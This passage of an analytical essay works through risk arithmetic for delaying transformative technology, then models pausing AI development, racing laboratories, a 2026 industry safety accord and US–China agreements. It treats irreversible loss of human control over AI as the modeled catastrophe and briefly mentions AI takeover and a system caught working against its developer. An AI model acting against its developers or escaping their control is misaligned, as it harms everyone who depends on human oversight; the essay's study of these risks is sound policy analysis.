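Suppose a society faces a step with a 10 percent risk and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which a successful step would end. Waiting a year adds about 0.1 percentage points of background risk. By the waiting rule described earlier, the delay is worthwhile if the year's work cuts the step risk by more than 0.1 points, or one hundredth of its initial level. For example, a year's delay would be justified if it cut the step risk to 9.8 percent, but not if it cut it only to 9.95 percent.

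The table repeats the calculation for other values. Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the table includes step risks of 3.3 and 30 percent as well as 10 percent.

| Background hazard per year | Share a year must remove, step risk 3.3% | Step risk 10% | Step risk 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 30% | 10% | 3.3% |

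If the background risk includes only Ord's clearest state risks, safety work has to remove just one part in 3,000 of a 10 percent step risk each year to offset a year's delay, and almost any useful research would do that. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, safety work has to remove a tenth of the step risk each year. Two people who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about delay because one classes engineered pandemics as a state risk and the other as a step risk.

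The background hazard may also change during the delay. If developers postpone only the most powerful AI while weaker systems spread, the danger from biology could grow. If the whole background hazard rose fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the required share would rise from 1 to 5 percent a year.

### An early sum for AI

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a calculation of this kind in *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking* (2015). The calculation was meant to show whether speeding up AI would make human extinction by 2100 more or less likely.

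The model's inputs came from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with 5 percentage points from AI. The model spreads the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year. It assumes that safe advanced AI would make all of those risks negligible.

| AI arrives earlier by | Other risk avoided | Rise in AI risk that would cancel the gain |
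|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 points | 3.3% |
| 5 years | 0.82 points | 16.5% |
| 10 years | 1.65 points | 32.9% |

The model doesn't include an estimate of how much the AI risk would rise, because its author found no simple and reasonable way to make one. The post gives an example in which 20 more years of research would halve the AI risk, from 5 to 2.5 percent. Each year of research would then remove an average of 0.125 percentage points of risk, less than the 0.16 points that each year of waiting adds, so speeding up would be safer. The post concludes that faster AI progress "could easily result in reduced net exposure" to the worst risks, but that other reasonable inputs give the opposite answer.

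A small change to the post's example reverses its conclusion. If research lowers the risk from AI by about 3.4 percent each year, halving it over 20 years, then having AI a year early would raise that risk from 5 to about 5.18 percent. The rise of 0.18 points is slightly more than the 0.16 points saved, so speeding up by a year would make extinction more likely.

Spreading the other risks evenly matters more, because it treats all 14 points as state risk, although some came from technologies that nobody had invented. Open Philanthropy acknowledges this with an example about atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. If AI would arrive in 2050 and this technology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 wouldn't reduce the danger from this technology, because AI would already have come first. Open Philanthropy also doubts that AI would remove the danger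 from nuclear weapons, and has little confidence in the survey's numbers, since people who attend such conferences are probably unusually worried.

The case for speed is weaker on Ord's figures than on the survey's. With a 10 percent AI risk and a background hazard of 0.09 percent a year, a relative rise of 0.9 percent in the AI risk would cancel the gain from a year's acceleration. If the background hazard includes only the clearest state risks, a relative rise of about 0.03 percent would be enough.

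### Bostrom's comparison and the Great Filter

Bostrom considered state risks before advanced AI low compared with the step risk from AI, so he argued in *Superintelligence* that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad. It brings AI sooner and lets developers build powerful systems by brute force, with less understanding of how they work. Ord's later estimates support this comparison of the risks if the doubtful rows are mostly step risks. If those rows are state risks, the two kinds of danger are about equal over the century.

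The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* report an objection by Kenzi Amodei, based on the Great Filter. Astronomers have never seen a sign of a civilisation around any of the about 10²² stars within view. At least one step between a lifeless star and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must therefore stop almost everyone who reaches it. If that step lies ahead of humanity, we will probably fail at it too.

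According to this argument, AI is unlikely to be the barrier that stops civilisations, because a hostile AI that took over its planet and spread through space would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. If a successful superintelligence would make civilisations fairly safe, the barrier probably comes before they build one. Amodei concluded that people should worry less about AI and more about earlier dangers, including ones nobody has thought of.

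Readers of the notes replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving its planet. Another reader thought the known dangers combined were far too weak to stop nearly every civilisation, and took this as evidence that we have already passed the barrier. The origin of life or of complex cells might be so rare that it alone explains the empty sky, in which case we can't learn anything about the future from the argument.

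Even if the barrier lies ahead, that is not a reason to go faster. The unknown danger before AI might come from a step in development, such as an experiment that every advanced civilisation eventually tries, and going faster would only bring that step closer. Other civilisations presumably developed at many different speeds, so if the barrier stopped nearly all of them, developing quickly doesn't seem to save a civilisation.

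### Clancy's one-year pause in science

The most detailed calculation is by Clancy, who asks whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for one year and then resumed. His model covers engineered pandemics but not the dangers of AI itself, and it includes effects on income and health as well as survival.

In the model, a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person, so the pause does no harm for 74 years. Economic growth from technology then drops from 1 to 0.75 percent for one year, and death rates are permanently higher than they would have been. The danger arrives much sooner, because a virus engineered in one advanced laboratory could spread across the world within weeks. Clancy assumes that a time of perils for biology begins in about 15 years and that the pause delays it by a year.

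Clancy estimates how dangerous that period would be using the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists made forecasts, debated them and then revised them. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all dangers as 6 percent for specialists and 1 percent for superforecasters. For biology, Clancy had forecasts from up to 89 superforecasters but only 14 specialists.

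| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of dying in an engineered pandemic, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of human extinction from one, per year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| A pause is better if the long-run future is worth more than | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 470 years |

The last row measures the future in years of the world's current total welfare. Its lower figures come from a more realistic model of health.

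If Clancy leaves out extinction, the pause does more harm than good under both groups' forecasts. For the pause to be worthwhile, the added yearly risk of death would have to reach about 0.13 to 0.15 percent. That is roughly the share of humanity that Covid-19 killed in 2021, repeated every year. Even the experts' forecast is less than a third of that.

Extinction changes the answer because the superforecasters' and experts' estimates of its risk differ by a factor of more than 140. In the version with more realistic health, and with the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present welfare. If that year also brings a 1 in 625,000 chance of extinction, the benefit and the risk balance when the future is worth 625,000 times 11 days, or about 19,000 years of present welfare. With the experts' risk of 1 in 4,375, they balance at only 95 years. On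 the experts' figures, someone who expects civilisation to last even a few centuries at today's standard of living should choose the pause.

Clancy thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. In the tournament, the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The third of participants most worried about AI also estimated the risk from natural disasters such as asteroids at over ten times what the least worried third did, which looks like general pessimism. In an earlier exercise, experts' central estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, when there was apparently one.

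Later results weaken the case for trusting one group over the other. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated progress in AI. Equal accuracy on such questions doesn't show which group is right about extinction, but it removes one reason to dismiss the experts.

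In the model, a pause improves safety partly because of an assumption about how the dangerous period ends. In the basic version, it ends only when something outside ordinary science, such as advanced AI, transforms the world, so a pause delays the start of the danger but not its end. If faster science brought both forward, it could shorten the period instead. The experts' forecasts are consistent with this, since they imply that the yearly risk of a major engineered pandemic falls from 0.41 percent before 2050 to 0.13 percent later in the century. A pause would also be useless if scientists had already made the dangerous discoveries and terrorists needed only better AI to use them.

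Clancy gives each of these two possibilities even odds. With his 25 percent credence in the experts, that implies about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He advises treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and mostly ignoring the effect of one on the other. But 6 percent is large for a danger of this kind. If the experts' extinction risk applies with that probability, faster science breaks even when the future is worth roughly 2,000 years, unless the equally likely case in which science shortens the danger offsets that risk. Many people who care about existential risk would value the future at far more than 2,000 years.

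### How much the numbers can settle

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. Clancy's two groups still disagreed after hearing each other's arguments, which supports that view for any policy that depends on a single figure. A break-even calculation doesn't require such precise estimates, because it can give the same answer across a wide range of them.

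If Ord's estimate of AI risk could be three times too high or too low, and the background hazard could lie anywhere between the lowest and highest values from different sortings of his table, a year's delay must remove between less than 0.01 percent and about 8 percent of the step risk to reduce overall risk. If safety work removes 10 percent a year, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios, delay reduces overall risk across that whole range. If it removes 1 percent, the estimates don't settle whether delay helps.

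None of these surveys included a question about how much risk a year of preparation would remove. Forecasters could compare the risk from building an AI system at one date with the risk from building the same system ten years later, after a further decade of safety research. Their answers would still be guesses, but they would estimate the quantity that the choice about speeding up progress depends on.

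## The pace of AI development

The case for slowing AI development depends on how much risk the extra time would remove. Several proposals to slow it appeared in 2026. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of this development.

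The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by a group that forecasts AI development, gives the US government four options:

- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making systems more capable
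- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that are at least nine months old
- a cap on the existential risk that each company creates, such as 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors

The group thinks the risk cap would be best if done well, because companies could still advance whenever they had strong evidence that doing so was safe. But it would take the longest to prepare, and companies would put pressure on the assessors. The example cap is also very loose. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

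A monthly cap on risk also doesn't limit the total risk unless someone limits the number of months. Three companies that each keep their risk at 1 percent a month create a total risk of 42 percent over 18 months and 59 percent over 30.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers must improve AI more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". According to Gan, Amodei thinks this could give developers a year or two to test AI systems, make them pursue the goals their developers intend, and learn to see what happens inside them.

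Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. His case for slowing down depends on this claim, because if the risk were fixed, a year or two of delay would only postpone it.

IFP, an American think tank, would make any slowdown conditional. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as into new applications of existing AI.

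### Adding safety knowledge to the two kinds of risk

Li Gan built his model of an AI laboratory under regulation to work out what such proposals could achieve. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses the top human experts at virtually all mental work. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan writes the hazard rate per month as

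(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly state risk from using a system of the current capability, k is the step risk from each unit of capability gained, and v is the number of units gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard rate, and knowledge gained from today's systems also protects people from later, stronger ones.

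Suppose first that nobody learns anything about safety, so S stays at zero. As before, slowing down adds state risk but leaves step risk unchanged. If each contributes 0.3 at full speed, the total is 0.6, which gives a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. At half speed, state risk doubles to 0.6 and step risk stays at 0.3, so the total rises to 0.9 and the chance of catastrophe to 59 percent.

In this model, slowing down therefore does harm unless people learn something in the meantime. In the example, safety knowledge would have to cut the hazard by a third on average to offset the longer exposure. If safety research produced nothing, minimum shares of computing power that stretched the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

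Because the model uses a speed exponent of 1, it leaves out any direct benefit of taking each step less hastily.

### A pause of twelve months

Gan took the numbers for his main scenario from an example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The group guessed that with capped risk, the United States could reduce the risk to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China.

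Gan represented the safer case as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research continuing as usual. He then calculated how productive that research would have to be for the pause to bring the risk down to 40 percent. The answer is that each month of research must remove about 8.3 percent of all the hazard that lies ahead:

- later hazard without a pause: 1.386
- later hazard after 12 months of learning: 1.386 × 0.356 ≈ 0.493
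- hazard added during the pause: 0.018
- new total: 0.493 + 0.018 = 0.511, or a 40 percent chance of catastrophe

The 75 and 40 percent figures are judgments that Gan used to fit the model. The AI Futures Project offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard safety is. The calculation therefore shows what people must believe about safety research if they accept both figures and think a pause would cause the reduction. It can't show that a pause would reduce the risk to 40 percent.

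Other values for that productivity give very different results. The table keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Later hazard after the pause | Hazard added during the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 0.493 | 0.018 | 40% |
| Half as high | 0.827 | 0.022 | 57% |
| A tenth as high | 1.250 | 0.027 | 72% |
| Zero | 1.386 | 0.028 | 76% |

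On these assumptions, an early pause is worth trying because it adds little risk if it fails. A month of waiting at the start adds only 0.00235 to the cumulative hazard. The pause lowers the total if research during that month removes more than about 0.17 percent of the 1.386 that lies ahead, and the fitted research productivity is fifty times that threshold. The added hazard is small because Gan assumes that the first systems are fairly safe and puts three quarters of the total hazard in the last three months. If the systems at the start were already dangerous, the pause would add more.

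The risk also depends on how the laboratory uses its computing power. If it moves the computing power it would have used for capability research into safety research, it learns about twice as fast, and the risk after the pause is 15 percent. If it devotes everything to serving customers, as in the first of the AI Futures Project's options, it learns half as fast and the risk is 57 percent. The group treats that option as a stopgap.

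### Why a late pause can raise the risk

In Gan's model, as in Binder's, another month of waiting helps if it removes more hazard than it adds. But in Gan's model, the danger of waiting grows as the systems become more capable. The table shows the effect of a brief pause at different dates, after which the laboratory continues along the same path. I calculated the figures from Gan's formulas as rates per month of pause.

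| Start of the pause | Hazard added by waiting | Later hazard removed by learning | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.002 | 0.119 | falls by 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 0.018 | 0.106 | falls by 0.088 |
| Month 16 | 0.088 | 0.079 | rises by 0.009 |
| Month 17 | 0.183 | 0.057 | rises by 0.126 |

By month 17, the laboratory is using a very capable system, and each month of use is dangerous. More than half of the total hazard has also passed, so less remains for new knowledge to reduce. A 12-month pause starting then would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 90 percent, whereas the same pause at the start would lower it to 40 percent.

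The AI Futures Project nevertheless cares most about slowing down late in AI development. It argues that going too fast is most dangerous then, and that extra time is more useful because smarter AI systems can help with safety research.

Gan tested this argument by varying two assumptions about a 12-month pause that also moves computing power into safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, it is still best to pause at the start. If half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end, the best time to pause is only slightly later, at month 2. If both are true, the best time is around month 9, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

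These results depend on the laboratory keeping its most capable system in use throughout the pause. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company that catches a system working against it should withdraw the system until good protections are in place. At month 17, a pause would lower the total risk if withdrawing the system removed more than about two thirds of the danger of waiting. A late pause is much easier to defend if developers can switch the system off, though they may have to keep running it to study it.

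Gan also leaves out any danger after the takeoff period. If the most capable systems remain dangerous for years afterward, knowledge gained late is still useful for a long time, which makes a late pause more valuable.

Finally, the calculations so far assume that development resumes at its old pace. Companies would probably have more computing power after a pause and could advance faster. In Gan's model this lowers the risk, because they pass through the dangerous later levels more quickly. Even if nobody learns anything, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster development afterwards subtracts 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

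Under the exposure argument, a sudden burst of progress after the pause could cancel the gain if the speed exponent is above 1. The AI Futures Project worries that such a burst could follow if an international agreement leaves a large stock of computing power unused and then collapses.

### Why competing laboratories go faster

A laboratory that wanted to slow down might lose its market to a rival. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning. If any of them causes a catastrophe, it destroys the value of all three.

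Suppose, with invented numbers, that three laboratories are each worth 100 and that a catastrophe would reduce all three to zero. One of them could finish sooner, but doing so would raise the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. The three would lose 9 in total on average, but the laboratory deciding counts only its own loss of 3. If finishing sooner is worth 5 to that laboratory, it will go ahead.

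Part of that gain also comes at its rivals' expense. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two others has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level. The industry gains nothing from this, because some laboratory wins the prize however fast they all move.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same share of computing power for capability research at every laboratory.

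| | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing laboratories accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas a reduction of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, but this competition is more dangerous because each laboratory ignores its rivals' losses. If laboratories still competed for the prize but counted all the harm from their own research, they would put only 3.1 percent of their computing power into capability research.

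Gan took the 18-month race from the AI Futures Project's example and chose the strength of the contest to match it, so that figure is not a prediction of the model. The 69 months are a result, but they depend on the same inputs. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule would lead to a takeoff period of about 48 months. If safety research produced nothing, neither the laboratories' choices nor the common rule would slow development, because extra time would only add danger.

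A pace of 69 months is not the best for humanity either, because the common rule maximises only the combined value of the laboratories. It leaves out the customers who would benefit from better AI and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe.

In the model, a laboratory that slows to the pace of the common rule on its own achieves about a quarter of the rule's reduction in risk. Its two rivals reduce their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A voluntary agreement among all three laboratories wouldn't last in the model, because each would gain by speeding up again.

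The race could also end if all three laboratories published their discoveries about capabilities immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign competitors could read the discoveries too, and Gan leaves those competitors out of this calculation.

### An agreement on safety without a limit on speed

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

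Under the accord, each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. It also promises to bring in an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't mention how fast companies may develop AI. Gan therefore concludes that it wouldn't slow the race, since each company would gain as much as before from being early.

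The audits could still make AI safer, though Gan's model doesn't cover how well they would work. To illustrate what more safety work might achieve, Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, far more than the accord requires. The risk from the race falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond to the lower danger by putting even more of their computing power into capability research. If the laboratories devote the same share to safety but also follow a common rule on speed, the risk is 4 percent.

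Leaders of AI companies have also supported slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the leading company might protect its lead, which is a reason to have someone else set the rule. Gan's results give no reason to think the companies would keep to a slower pace without a rule.

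### Rivals in other countries

A US rule can bind American companies but not Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods, and China would have less to learn from them as the gap closed.

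Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built these estimates into a model of two countries. The model matches them only if the country behind gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's work. If that country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The leader's room to slow down therefore depends heavily on how much of its rival's progress comes from the leader's work.

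Slowing down can also make the world less safe. In the same model, safety research is only half as productive in the country that is behind. A monthly risk cap in the leading country, or a rule that its laboratories do research only with older models, lowers the risk from those laboratories. But both rules cause most of their delay late in the takeoff period, when systems are very capable and the rival can catch up, so the total risk from the two countries rises. Minimum shares of computing power avoid this problem by spreading the delay more evenly.

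The AI Futures Project replies that racing has the same danger, because American companies can't yet protect their systems from foreign governments. China might steal a highly capable model soon after an American company built it. Time spent improving security could therefore lengthen the lead that matters most. If China were about to take over, the United States could also speed up again.

An international agreement could provide more time. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause together from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and checking data centres. Gan finds that such an agreement gets harder to maintain as computing power grows. In his example, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work at the start of a pause, but less than six months if it did so two years in. The other country would then have less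 time to respond, so both must pay for closer monitoring.

On his assumptions about what each country gains, the agreement remains worthwhile for about 19 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. All three periods are well short of five years, though they depend on payoffs he invented for each country. An agreement that also limited the supply of new chips would address the cause of the problem.

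### If safety research is too slow

Gan shows that a government can't always keep a promise to hold monthly risk below a cap while also ensuring that no advance arrives more than a year late. In his scenario, the cap is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without safety knowledge, the state risk from the most capable system would be 57 times the combined cap, so researchers would have to halve that risk about 5.84 times to meet the cap.

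If all computing power goes to safety research, and that research is as productive as in the main scenario, each halving takes 2.94 months and all the required halvings take 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumed, even 30 months spent entirely on it would not be enough. The government would then have to accept more risk or more delay, or find a less dangerous way to build the system.

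Gan also describes a plan that works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumed. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then develop AI at the original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. At the 69 percent minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

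Customers get nothing from the laboratory for 30 months under this plan, and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The losses could include cures for diseases, which IFP lists among the possible benefits of faster AI progress. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom gives such deaths much more weight in his calculations than Gan does, because Gan measures lost services separately and never weighs them against the risk of catastrophe.

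Knowing more about how productive safety research is would reduce this loss. If the government could be sure that the research was at least as productive as Gan assumed, the laboratory could keep both promises by doing seven and a half months of safety work at the start. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value instead of 13 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be about 8 percent. But nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.
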